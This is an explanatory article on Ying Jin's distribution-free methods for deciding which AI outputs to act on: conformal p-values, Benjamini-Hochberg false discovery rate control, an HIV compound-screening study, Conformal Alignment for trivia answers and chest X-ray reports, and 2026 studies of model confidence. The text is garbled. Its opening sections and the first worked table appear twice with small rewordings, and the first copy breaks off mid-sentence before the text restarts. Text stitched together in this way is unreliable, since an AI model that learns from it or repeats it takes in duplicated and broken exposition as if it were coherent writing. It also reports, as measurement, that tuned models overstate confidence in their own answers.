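# Ying Jin's case for distribution-free statistical guarantees in deploying AI systems

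## Jin's position and the drug-screening study behind it

Ying Jin is an assistant professor of statistics and data science at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. She earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2024 under Emmanuel Candès and Dominik Rothenhäusler, then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Much of her research concerns how to decide which of an AI model's outputs to act on when some are wrong and checking them all would cost too much. Jin proposes making that decision with a procedure whose error rate has a proven bound. A drug company, for example, would send the compounds that pass the procedure to the laboratory, with a guarantee that on average no more than, say, 10% of them are duds. It would drop the rest or leave them to a chemist's judgement.

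On her homepage, Jin lists "confident deployment of black-box prediction models in critical domains" as one of her two subjects. A black-box model is one that people use only through its inputs and outputs, with no assumption about how it works inside. In a May 2024 note on the same page, she writes that outputs from foundation models, the large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many tasks, "must align with human values before their use". Her example of alignment is modest, a medical report as good as one a human would write. In *Research areas*, she asks when people can trust a model's outputs and discusses turning guarantees into "trust/defer policies". In January 2024 she gave an online seminar called "Selecting Trusted Decisions From AI Black Boxes", and that winter she gave a talk subtitled "From Calibrated Uncertainty to Trusted Decisions" at twelve university departments.

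Jin objects that existing practice certifies the average case, while decisions concern selected cases. In the abstract of her touring talk, *Model-Free Selective Inference*, she says that an on-average guarantee can be insufficient once people use predictions to pick candidates. Her 2025 award lecture, *Model-free selective inference with conformal prediction*, connects this to the winner's curse, in which the top entries in a noisy ranking tend to be worse than they look. She has since applied the point to medicine in the talk *Act or Defer*, whose objectives include understanding why average accuracy alone is not enough.

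Jin's pages, abstracts and papers do not say that nobody should ever use an output that fails the procedure. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) comes closest, summing up the philosophy of selective prediction, an older line of work on models that may decline to answer, as "we only deploy a model when confident". In *Conformal Alignment*, a paper on language-model answers and chest X-ray reports, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) write that "only high-quality reports should be handed over to doctors". They abstain from deploying the outputs that their method does not select, but they add that human experts can evaluate those outputs. So "only" is an interpretation of the rule to abstain, and a fair one as long as it refers to automatic use. An output without a certificate may still be good, and a person who checks it is free to use it.

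### Coverage, false discoveries and power

The guarantee is easiest to understand in drug screening. A company wants a shortlist of compounds from its large library. A laboratory has tested some of the compounds against a disease target, and a model trained on part of those results scores every untested one.

Calibration data are cases with known correct answers that are kept out of training and used to set the acceptance threshold. Here they are compounds that have already been tested. The guarantee requires them to be exchangeable with the new cases, meaning that reordering the calibration and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this requirement. Jin and Candès (2022) point out in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* that a random sample from a fixed library, a common way of choosing which compounds to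 test first, also satisfies it. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, and the rest of Jin's work on selection builds on it. Its theorem makes almost no other assumptions about the data and none about the model's accuracy. The bound is distribution-free, because it holds whatever distribution the data come from, and finite-sample, because it holds at the actual number of cases and not only as that number approaches infinity.

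The error that the theorem bounds is the false discovery rate, or FDR: the expected share of wrong cases among those selected. Its counterpart is power, the expected share of the truly good cases that the procedure selects. In symbols, with E for the expected value,

FDR = E[ bad cases selected / max(1, cases selected) ]

Power = E[ good cases selected / max(1, good cases available) ]

The max(1, …) makes a ratio zero when its denominator would otherwise be zero. A procedure that selects nothing therefore has an FDR of zero, the best possible value, but also a power of zero, so both numbers are needed to evaluate a procedure.

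Jin starts from conformal prediction, an older technique that uses calibration data to build, for each new case, a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. A 90% set for a compound might be "active" or "active or inactive"; the latter is always right but gives the chemist no information. The 90% is marginal coverage, the rate at which sets contain the truth, averaged over all cases. It is not guaranteed to hold within a subset that someone picks out afterwards.

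### What went wrong with the HIV compounds

Jin and Candès show how much this matters on a public dataset of 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% are active. They split the data at random, using 60% to train a small neural network, 20% for calibration and 20% to stand in for new compounds, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They then tried the obvious rule of shortlisting every compound whose prediction set contains only the label "active".

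The conformal prediction sets missed the truth about 10% of the time at the 90% level, as the theory requires. Yet about 80% of the shortlisted compounds were inactive. Even at the 99% level, more than 35% were false discoveries.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true at once. Of 1,000 compounds, 30 are active. The prediction set is "active" alone for 25 of the active compounds and 97 of the inactive ones, and "active or inactive" for the other 878. A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so only 97 sets are wrong, or 9.7%, which is within the 10% allowance. But the shortlist consists of the 122 compounds whose set is "active" alone, and 97 of those, or 79.5%, are inactive. Nearly all of the coverage comes from the 878 uninformative sets, whose compounds are not on the shortlist.

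In the real data, about one compound in ten received the single label "active" at the 90% level. Only 3% of the library was active, so even with a flawless ranking, seven of every ten compounds on that list would have been inactive. Most of the 80% therefore comes from the list being longer than the number of active compounds, and no improvement to the network would have removed it. At the 99% level, the list held about 1% of the compounds, few enough that all of them could have been active, so the false leads there came from the network's mistakes.

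Prediction sets come with no guarantee about shortlists, but people make shortlists from them. Jin and Candès cite a sizeable literature that applies conformal prediction to compound activity, and they describe its selection rules as heuristic. One such rule is to pick compounds with a high predicted value and a fairly short prediction interval.

### Conformal selection, step by step

Their remedy, which later papers call conformal selection, still uses the calibration data, but for each new compound it counts how many known inactive compounds the model rated at least as highly.

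Let n be the number of calibration cases and m the number of new ones. Every case has a score from the model, higher when the model rates it more likely to be good. A calibration case is bad if its known outcome falls short of what the user wants (here, if the compound is inactive). The conformal p-value of a new case is

p = (1 + number of bad calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

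A small p-value means that the new case scores higher than nearly all the known bad ones. Gui and colleagues use this form of the p-value. Jin and Candès give a more general version, with random tie-breaking and a choice of scoring rules. It is essentially the same as this one under the rule they recommend for yes-or-no outcomes.

The p-value has one property on which everything else depends. For any t between 0 and 1,

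P(p ≤ t and the new case is bad) ≤ t

This follows from exchangeability. If we line up the n calibration cases and the new case, with the bad ones first, from highest score to lowest, and then the good ones, the new case is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. If it is bad, its p-value is its position divided by n + 1. The chance that it is bad and among the first k is therefore at most k/(n + 1).

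The formula limits the chance that a case is bad and also gets a small p-value. A textbook p-value has a stronger property, which limits the chance of a small value given that the case is bad. Conformal selection does not guarantee this, and Jin and Candès construct an example in which more than 9% of bad cases get a p-value of 0.05 or less. The weaker property is still enough for FDR control, and it gives the method somewhat more power. Dividing by the number of bad calibration cases plus one, instead of n + 1, would give the textbook property, but every p-value would be larger, so the shortlist could only stay the same or shrink. The choice matters more when good cases are common. In the HIV data, 97% of compounds are inactive, so the two denominators are nearly equal and the choice makes little difference.

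The next step is to decide how small a p-value must be for a compound to be selected. A fixed cutoff doesn't work, because the rule that failed in the previous section was equivalent to one. A compound's p-value is (ties aside) the smallest error level at which its prediction set excludes the label "inactive", so that rule accepted every p-value up to 0.10, regardless of how long the resulting list was or how few of its compounds were active. Conformal selection instead uses the data to set the cutoff, through the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995 for testing many hypotheses together. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, where α is the FDR level the user has chosen. It then selects the first k cases, or none if no such k exists.

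A second invented example uses n = 99 calibration cases (so the denominator is 100), five new cases, and α = 0.10.

| k | Bad calibration cases scoring at least as high | p-value | Bound, 0.10 × k/5 | Estimated error share, 5 × p/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 5 | 39 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 40% |

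The third p-value is within its bound and the fourth and fifth are not, so the procedure selects three cases. The last p-value within its bound determines how many cases the procedure selects, so it would still have selected all three if the second p-value had been 0.05, above its bound of 0.04.

The right-hand column gives the same rule in a form that I suspect most users would find more natural to check.

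## Jin's position and the drug-screening study behind it

Ying Jin is an assistant professor of statistics and data science at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. She received her doctorate from Stanford in 2024 under Emmanuel Candès and Dominik Rothenhäusler, then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Much of her research concerns how to decide which of an AI model's outputs to act on when some are wrong and checking them all would cost too much. Jin proposes to make that decision with a procedure whose error rate has a proven bound. A drug company, for example, would send the compounds that pass the procedure to the laboratory, with a guarantee that on average no more than, say, 10% of them are duds. It would drop the rest or leave them to a chemist's judgement.

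On her homepage, Jin lists "confident deployment of black-box prediction models in critical domains" as one of her two subjects. People use a black-box model only through its inputs and outputs, without assuming anything about how it works inside. She goes further in a May 2024 note on the same page, writing that outputs from foundation models, the large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many tasks, "must align with human values before their use". "Align" has a modest meaning here, since her example is a medical report as good as one a human would write. In *Research areas*, she asks when people can trust a model's outputs and speaks of turning guarantees into "trust/defer policies". Her talks have similar titles. In January 2024 she gave an online seminar called "Selecting Trusted Decisions From AI Black Boxes", and that winter she gave a talk subtitled "From Calibrated Uncertainty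 to Trusted Decisions" at twelve university departments.

Jin objects that existing practice certifies performance on average, even though people make decisions about selected cases. In the abstract of that touring talk, *Model-Free Selective Inference*, she argues that an on-average guarantee can be insufficient once people use predictions to pick candidates. In a 2025 award lecture, *Model-free selective inference with conformal prediction*, she connects this to the winner's curse, the tendency of whatever comes top of a noisy ranking to be worse than it looks. She has since applied the point to medicine in the talk *Act or Defer*, whose listed objectives include understanding why average accuracy alone is not enough.

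Jin's pages, abstracts and papers do not say that nobody should ever use an output that fails the procedure. The closest statement is in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, where Bai and Jin (2026) sum up the philosophy of selective prediction, an older line of work on models that may decline to answer, as "we only deploy a model when confident". In *Conformal Alignment*, a paper on language-model answers and chest X-ray reports, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) write that "only high-quality reports should be handed over to doctors". They abstain from deploying the outputs that their method does not select, but add that human experts can evaluate them. Saying that only certified outputs should be used is therefore an interpretation of the rule to abstain, and it is fair as long as it refers to automatic use. An output without a certificate may still be good, and a person who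 checks it is free to use it.

### Coverage, false discoveries and power

The guarantee is easiest to understand in drug screening. A company wants to shortlist compounds from a large library it owns. A laboratory has tested some of them against a disease target, and a model trained on part of those results scores every untested compound.

Calibration data are cases with known correct answers that are kept out of training and used to set the acceptance threshold. Here they are compounds that have already been tested. The guarantee requires them to be exchangeable with the new cases, meaning that reordering the calibration and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. Jin and Candès (2022) point out in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023) that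 a random sample from a fixed library, a common way of choosing which compounds to test first, does too. Their theorem assumes almost nothing else about the data and nothing about the model's accuracy. The bound is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever distribution the data come from, and finite-sample, meaning it holds for the actual number of cases and not only as that number grows to infinity.

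The error that the theorem bounds is the false discovery rate, or FDR: the expected share of wrong cases among those selected. Its counterpart is power, the expected share of the truly good cases that the procedure selects. In symbols, with E for the expected value,

FDR = E[ bad cases selected / max(1, cases selected) ]

Power = E[ good cases selected / max(1, good cases available) ]

The max(1, …) sets a ratio to zero when its denominator would otherwise be zero. A procedure that selects nothing therefore has an FDR of zero but also a power of zero, so one needs both numbers to judge a procedure.

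Jin starts from conformal prediction, an older technique that uses calibration data to build, for each new case, a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. A 90% set for a compound might be "active", or it might be "active or inactive", which is always correct but doesn't help the chemist. The 90% is marginal coverage, the rate at which sets contain the true answer, averaged over all cases. The guarantee does not apply to a subset of cases that someone selects afterwards.

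### What went wrong with the HIV compounds

Jin and Candès show how much this matters on a dataset of 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, about 3% of which are active. They split the data at random, using 60% to train a small neural network, 20% for calibration and 20% to stand in for new compounds, and repeated this 100 times. They then tried the obvious rule of shortlisting every compound whose prediction set contains only the label "active".

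Across all compounds, the 90% prediction sets failed to contain the true outcome about 10% of the time, as intended. Yet about 80% of the shortlisted compounds were inactive. At the 99% level, more than 35% of shortlisted compounds were still inactive.

An invented example shows how both figures can be true at once. Suppose 30 of 1,000 compounds are active. The set is "active" alone for 25 of the active compounds and 97 of the inactive ones, and "active or inactive" for the other 878. A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so only 97 of the 1,000 sets are wrong, or 9.7%, which is within the 10% allowance. But 97 of the 122 compounds on the shortlist are inactive, or 79.5%. The 878 uninformative sets account for nearly all of the coverage, and none of their compounds are on the shortlist.

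In the real data, about one compound in ten received the single label "active" at the 90% level. Only 3% of the library was active, so even a perfect ranking would have produced a list that was 70% inactive compounds. Most of the 80% false leads therefore follows from the length of the list, and no improvement to the network would have removed it. At the 99% level, the list held about 1% of the compounds, few enough that all of them could have been active, so the false leads there came from the network's mistakes.

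Prediction sets don't come with a guarantee about shortlists, but people make shortlists from them. Jin and Candès cite a substantial literature that applies conformal prediction to compound activity, and they describe its selection rules as heuristic. One such rule is to pick compounds with a high predicted value and a fairly short prediction interval.

### Conformal selection, step by step

Their solution, which later papers call conformal selection, uses the calibration data differently. For each new compound, it counts the known inactive compounds that the model rated at least as highly.

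Let n be the number of calibration cases and m the number of new ones. Every case has a score from the model, higher when the model rates it more likely to be good. A calibration case is bad if its known outcome falls short of what the user wants (here, if the compound is inactive). The conformal p-value of a new case is

p = (1 + number of bad calibration cases scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

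A small p-value means the new case outscores nearly all the known bad ones. Gui and colleagues use this form of the p-value. Jin and Candès state a more general version, with random tie-breaking and a choice of scoring rules. It reduces to essentially the same form under the scoring rule they recommend for yes-or-no outcomes.

Everything else depends on one property. For any t between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ t and the new case is bad) ≤ t

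This follows from ranking the n calibration cases and the new case together, with the bad cases first, from highest score to lowest, and then the good ones. Exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If it is bad, its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1. The chance that it is bad and ranks among the first k is therefore at most k/(n + 1).

The formula limits the chance that a case is bad *and* gets a small p-value. A textbook p-value limits the chance of a small value *given* that the case is bad. Conformal selection does not guarantee this, and Jin and Candès construct an example in which more than 9% of bad cases get a p-value of 0.05 or less. The weaker property is still enough for FDR control, and it gives the method some extra power. Dividing by the number of bad calibration cases plus one, instead of n + 1, would restore the textbook property,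 but every p-value would be larger and the shortlist could only stay the same or shrink. The choice hardly matters for HIV, where 97% of compounds are inactive and the two denominators are nearly equal. It matters more when good cases are common.

A fixed p-value cutoff does not work for selecting compounds. Ties aside, a compound's p-value is the smallest error level at which its prediction set drops the label "inactive", so the failed rule from the HIV experiment amounts to accepting every p-value up to 0.10, however few good compounds there are to find. Conformal selection instead sets the cutoff from the data, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995 for testing many hypotheses together. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, where α is the FDR level that the user has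 chosen. It then selects the first k cases, or none if there is no such k.

A second invented example has n = 99 calibration cases (so the denominator is 100), five new cases, and α = 0.10.

| k | Bad calibration cases scoring at least as high | p-value | Bound, 0.10 × k/5 | Estimated error share, 5 × p/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 8.3% |
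| 4 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 15% |
| 5 | 39 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 40% |

The third p-value is within its bound and the fourth and fifth are not, so the procedure selects three cases. The number selected depends only on the last p-value that is within its bound. If the second p-value had been 0.05, above its bound of 0.04, the procedure would still have selected all three.

The right-hand column shows the same rule in a more intuitive form. If the third case's score is the threshold, four of the 99 calibration cases are bad and score at least that high. Adding one to the numerator and denominator makes this 5 in 100, so the expected number of bad cases at or above the threshold among five new ones is 0.25. Three new cases score that high, so the estimated error share is 0.25/3, or 8.3%. Lowering the threshold to include the fourth case raises the estimate to 0.6/4, or 15%, which is above α. Benjamini-Hochberg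 amounts to choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate within α.

The 10% is an average over many repetitions, each with fresh calibration data and new cases. In a single batch of three selections, the true error share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and the guarantee does not determine which. The guarantee also applies only to the list as a whole. Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Diversifying conformal selections* that a subset of an FDR-controlled list will not in general keep the same FDR, so a chemist who picks favourites from the shortlist can no longer rely on the guarantee.

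The p-values all depend on the same calibration cases, so an unlucky calibration set pushes them all in the same direction. This is a problem because Benjamini-Hochberg is not guaranteed to work under every kind of dependence. Jin and Candès prove that when the data are independent draws, the dependence is of a positive kind under which the procedure still works, and they give a separate proof for exchangeable data.

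### The measured results

On the HIV compounds, the measured FDR, averaged over the 100 random splits, was just under each target. Each split had about 8,200 new compounds.

| FDR target | Measured FDR | Power | Compounds selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.57% | 7.88% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

At the 10% target, the shortlist has only 26 or 27 compounds. About 24 of them are active, but the list misses more than nine in ten of the active compounds in the library. The p-value cutoff is roughly 0.0003, compared with 0.10 for the rule that gave 80% false discoveries. Jin and Candès trained their network for only three passes over the data so that the experiment would run on ordinary processors, and they note that a better model might find more. The FDR bound holds even with a weak model, which is the method's main attraction. Its limit is that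 a weak model finds fewer active compounds, and the shortlist may be empty if the model cannot tell good compounds from bad.

On an easier task, by contrast, the same procedure found almost all the qualified candidates in a recruitment dataset of 215 applicants, at error targets of 20% and 50%. The authors also tested it on 30,060 drug-target pairs, to find those that bind more strongly than 70%, 80% or 90% of the training pairs for the same drug target. It found a smaller share of the qualifying pairs as this threshold rose. The error share stayed within the error target on average throughout, but at the 10% target it varied noticeably from run to run.

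The random splits made the calibration and test compounds exchangeable. The close match in the table therefore confirms the theorem where its assumption holds, but does not show how the method would perform on a library of unfamiliar compounds. Jin calls exchangeability the method's most important assumption, and has worked with Candès on a weighted version of the method for some kinds of distribution shift.

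An older way to make a shortlist safe is the Bonferroni correction, which accepts a case only if its p-value is at most α/m. In the five-case example, the cutoff would be 0.02, and two cases would pass where Benjamini-Hochberg selects three. The gap widens quickly as m grows. For the comparison on the HIV data, Jin and Candès had to cut the test set to 1,000 compounds, because the full set would have made the Bonferroni cutoff smaller than any p-value the calibration data could produce. Even then, conformal selection had much higher power, with an FDR almost exactly on target. They also ran simulations with eight kinds of artificial data, three learning algorithms and a 10% target, in which Bonferroni had almost no power. With 1,000 calibration cases and 100 new ones, the cutoff was 0.001, so a new case had to outscore every bad case in the calibration set to pass. Bonferroni limits the chance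 of even a single false selection, but a company that can tolerate a few wasted assays would give up many good compounds for that protection.

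## Language-model answers and chest X-ray reports

A laboratory can test whether a compound is active, but there is no equivalent assay for text. Anyone applying conformal selection to a language model's output must therefore first decide what makes an output good, and then find a way to score new outputs. Gui and colleagues supply both steps in Conformal Alignment, their 2024 version of the method for foundation models. "Alignment" here means any property that a user wants an output to have. It does not refer to the model's goals.

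### From reference answers to a cutoff

The method starts from prompts for which experts have already written references, such as correct answers to quiz questions or radiologists' reports on X-rays. The foundation model produces an output for each prompt, and a fixed rule compares it with the reference and marks it good or bad. Gui and colleagues split these labelled cases at random, using 20% to tune the features described in the next paragraph, 50% to train a small predictor of whether an output is good, and 30% for calibration. New prompts have no references, so the predictor's score replaces the drug model's score in the conformal p-value, and Benjamini-Hochberg picks the cutoff as before. Outputs above the cutoff are used unedited, whereas some other conformal methods return several candidate answers or delete doubtful claims.

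The predictor can be as simple as a logistic regression. Most of its features come from asking the model the same question 20 times and measuring how well the answers agree, for example by how many words they share or how many different meanings they express. Another feature is the self-evaluation score, the probability a language model gives when asked whether its own answer is true. As with the drug model, a poor predictor lowers power, but the FDR bound still holds. Gui and colleagues note in their conference slides that the ideal score would increase with the true probability that an output is good given its prompt.

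### Trivia questions

The first test used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset with reference answers, and two language models, OPT-13B from 2022 and LLaMA-2-13B-chat from 2023. An answer counted as good if it scored at least 0.3 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Each run selected from 500 new questions, and the results are averages over 500 runs.

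The measured FDR stayed within its target at every level. At a 5% target, power was as high as 0.50 for LLaMA-2 and close to zero for OPT. Much of that gap comes from the models' difference in accuracy. When the target is loose enough for every answer to pass, the measured FDR equals the model's overall error rate, which was about 25% for LLaMA-2 and 50% for OPT. LLaMA-2 therefore got roughly 375 of the 500 questions right. At the 5% target, the method passed about half of those correct answers, along with about ten wrong ones. The other 300 or so answers would go to a person for checking, and more than half of them were right.

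Gui and colleagues tried 100, 500 and 2,000 labelled cases and concluded that a few hundred are enough. More labels raised power slightly, mostly at strict targets, and made the results steadier from run to run. With few labels, it is harder to select answers at a strict target because the smallest possible p-value is larger. Out of 100 labelled cases, only 30 go to calibration, so no p-value can be smaller than 1/31. With 500 new answers and a 5% target, Benjamini-Hochberg then selects no answers unless at least 323 pass together. This minimum falls to 67 with 500 labelled cases and to 17 with 2,000.

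### Chest X-rays

For the medical test, the authors built their own report writer by joining a pre-trained image model to GPT-2 and tuning the pair on 43,300 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a database of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They graded the generated reports with CheXbert, a program that converts a report into 14 labels, each recording whether the report lists a finding as present. A generated report counted as good if at least 12 of its labels matched those of the radiologist's report. The model produced no self-evaluation score, so the predictor relied on agreement among ten reports generated for each image.

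The FDR again stayed within its target, and 500 labelled reports were enough for useful power, though power was lower than on the trivia questions. The paper attributes this to a harder task and a model with limited training. In one example, the model described a substantially enlarged heart, but the radiologist had seen a normal-sized one. The predictor gave that report a score of 0.194, well below the cutoff of 0.592, so the method withheld it.

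### The same score, with and without calibration

A simpler rule would be to trust the model's own confidence score. Gui and colleagues tested this by accepting every answer whose self-evaluation score was at least 1 − α, so a 10% error limit means accepting every answer scored at 90% or higher. If the scores were true probabilities, the rule would keep errors within the limit and even be too cautious, since many accepted answers would have less than a 10% chance of being wrong. On TriviaQA, the rule exceeded the error limit and found fewer of the good answers than Conformal Alignment. On CoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it exceeded the limit at every level.

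The authors also trained the predictor on the self-evaluation score alone and ran the full procedure. The FDR bound now held for both language models, but power was poor, and for OPT it was near zero at strict targets. Measures of word overlap among the 20 answers gave much higher power.

A logistic regression with one input can only preserve or reverse the order of the scores, so calibration added no knowledge about which answers were right. It moved the cutoff to one supported by labelled cases. The conformal p-value depends only on how cases rank, so the same answers would pass if a model inflated all its confidence scores without changing their order. Jin objects to reading such scores as probabilities, but her own method uses them as inputs.

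### Do current models judge themselves better?

OPT and LLaMA-2 were already old when the paper appeared, and current models are far stronger. If the current models' confidence were reliable, a user could skip the calibration step, but the evidence from 2026 on whether it is reliable is mixed.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model then attempted them, and 87 were suitable for the main analysis. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a much easier task, a quiz on reading values from charts.

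| Source | Model and task | Mean stated confidence | Share correct or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6-sol, chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Sánchez | Fable 5, chart quiz | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Sánchez | Gemini-3.1-Pro, chart quiz | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Models from the same GPT-5.6 family had confidence that matched their accuracy almost exactly on charts but was too high by a factor of six on conjectures. A correction learned on one task would be useless on the other, so the labelled cases have to come from the task at hand.

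The model's forecasts for the conjectures were informative. In about 71% of pairs of one conjecture it solved and one it didn't, the solved one had the higher forecast, where chance would give 50%. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. These forecasts help a mathematician decide where to use computing time, but no cutoff on them would give a list that is 90% solved, and conformal selection at a 10% target would usually return an empty list. Chart reading and document search may also differ in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez writes that models answering questions from a folder of documents state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. Conformal selection would select almost nothing with such a score.

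Some models do well at stating how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored each on the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105, and Opus tended to be underconfident. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

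In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the closest follow-up to the 2024 comparison, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the same self-evaluation score on six newer open-weight models. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made calibration worse. The tuned models also gave an answer about 16 percentage points more probability, on average, when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Gui and colleagues noticed that LLaMA-2 was more overconfident than OPT, and suggest that more powerful models may be more overconfident. But their LLaMA-2 was a chat model and their OPT was not, so the tuning could equally be the cause.

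Language models show a similar weakness on medical questions. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even highly accurate models often fail to abstain when uncertain. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped, but using larger models or more advanced prompts made little difference.

A user cannot tell in advance whether a given model's confidence is trustworthy on a given task. Checking this requires labelled cases, and once a user has those, conformal selection takes little extra work.

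### Who decides what counts as good

The guarantee depends on the grading rule's definition of a good output. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's labels can differ from a human's, and they suggest using human labels instead. In one of their examples, LLaMA-2 was asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret* and answered "Kit Kat Klub". The reference answer was "KitKat", and the answer was wrong under the word-overlap rule. The predictor's score of 0.505 was above the cutoff of 0.388, so a correct answer was selected and counted as a false discovery.

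The X-ray rule can err in the more dangerous direction. It allows any two mismatched labels, however serious, so a report that omits a collapsed lung but gets everything else right can still count as good. The experiments could not reveal either kind of error, because they used the same rule to grade the calibration cases and the new ones.

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, examined how label errors affect the guarantee. They simulated 1,000 calibration cases and 100 new ones, adding random errors to the calibration outcomes. When the errors made outcomes look better than they were, the FDR rose well above its target, because bad cases mislabeled as good drop out of the count in the p-value formula and every p-value shrinks. Errors in the other direction kept the FDR low but greatly reduced power, and even errors that averaged zero reduced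 it by more than 20%. A lenient grader can therefore break the guarantee, while a strict or careless one tends to leave good outputs unselected. Yu and colleagues propose a correction, but they prove that it controls the FDR only as the sample grows without limit, so it lacks the original finite-sample guarantee.

Real graders' errors may also be less random than these. On the trivia questions, the grading rule gave credit for words shared with the reference answer, and the best features measured words shared among the model's answers. The predictor may therefore have learned partly to predict word overlap with the reference instead of correctness.

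The obvious remedy is for people to grade the labelled cases. A hospital's radiologists could manage to compare a few hundred generated reports with the originals. Some noise would remain because radiologists disagree, but the guarantee would then concern their judgement rather than a program's.

### An average over many batches

An FDR of 10% would allow lists that are error-free nine times in ten and entirely wrong the tenth time, so a hospital that runs the procedure once may reasonably want to know the share of errors in its own batch.

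*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival method with a stronger kind of guarantee. The method accepts an answer when a measure of the model's uncertainty falls below a threshold. For each possible threshold, it counts how many calibration answers pass and how many of those are wrong, then computes an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. If 100 answers pass and four are wrong, the observed rate is 4% and the 95% limit is 8.9%. COIN chooses the loosest threshold whose limit is at most α. With 95% confidence, the long-run error rate among accepted answers is then at most α.

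The proof also requires the true error rate to rise as the threshold loosens, which Wang and colleagues describe as typical, and the confidence limit to be at most α at every tighter threshold too. Taken literally, no dataset can meet the second condition, because a threshold that passes only one answer has a limit of 95% even if that answer is correct. In practice, a user has to start the search at a threshold that passes a few dozen answers.

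Wang and colleagues say Conformal Alignment is slow, because it compares each new answer with the whole calibration set, and that it rejects many correct answers. They give no running times, and comparing one number with a few hundred others takes almost no time next to generating 20 answers to a question. COIN does have a practical advantage, because it fixes its threshold once and can then handle answers one at a time, while Benjamini-Hochberg needs the whole batch.

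The charge about correct answers rests on large differences in power. COIN had a power of 0.85 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, with the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a 15% error limit. That was 0.36 higher than Conformal Alignment. On TriviaQA the gap reached 0.40 at a 19% limit. A variant of COIN had a power of 0.92 on CommonsenseQA with Vicuna-13B and a 25% limit, which was 0.44 higher.

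These figures depend on an unusual scoring rule. Wang and colleagues recorded a test run's power as zero whenever its error share exceeded the limit. Conformal Alignment is designed to bring the average error share close to the limit, so roughly half of its runs will exceed it. It would therefore score about 0.5 even if it kept every correct answer. Its implied scores in the two CommonsenseQA comparisons are 0.49 and 0.48.

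COIN's own results support this. The variant in the Vicuna test uses a looser confidence limit (from Hoeffding's inequality), so on the same data it can't accept any answer that the standard version rejects. Yet it scored 0.13 higher. Accepting fewer answers can raise the score only by reducing the number of runs that get a zero. A comparison without the penalty would show how much of COIN's lead doesn't depend on it.

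The two methods control different quantities, although Wang and colleagues call both FDR. Conformal Alignment limits the share of errors in a batch, averaged over fresh draws of calibration data and new cases. COIN limits the long-run error rate of one fixed threshold for 95% of calibration sets. A user who will keep the same threshold for months has good reason to prefer COIN's guarantee, but it doesn't cover a single batch. If the long-run rate is exactly 10%, a batch of 20 accepted answers will contain four or more errors about 13% of the time.

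Jin has since worked on the single-batch problem. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) concede in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the share of errors in a given dataset can be well above the FDR, and that an average "may be of little comfort" to someone with one study. They add that a user who switches from 5% to 10% after finding too few selections loses the guarantee.

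Their solution relies on exchangeability, under which the ranks of new cases among calibration cases follow a known distribution that depends only on the number of each. Simulating those ranks thousands of times gives a cap on the number of bad cases below each p-value cutoff, set so that all the caps hold at once in 90% of simulations. Dividing the cap by the number of cases selected gives an upper bound on the share of errors in that batch. Because the bound covers all cutoffs together, the user can choose a cutoff after seeing the results.

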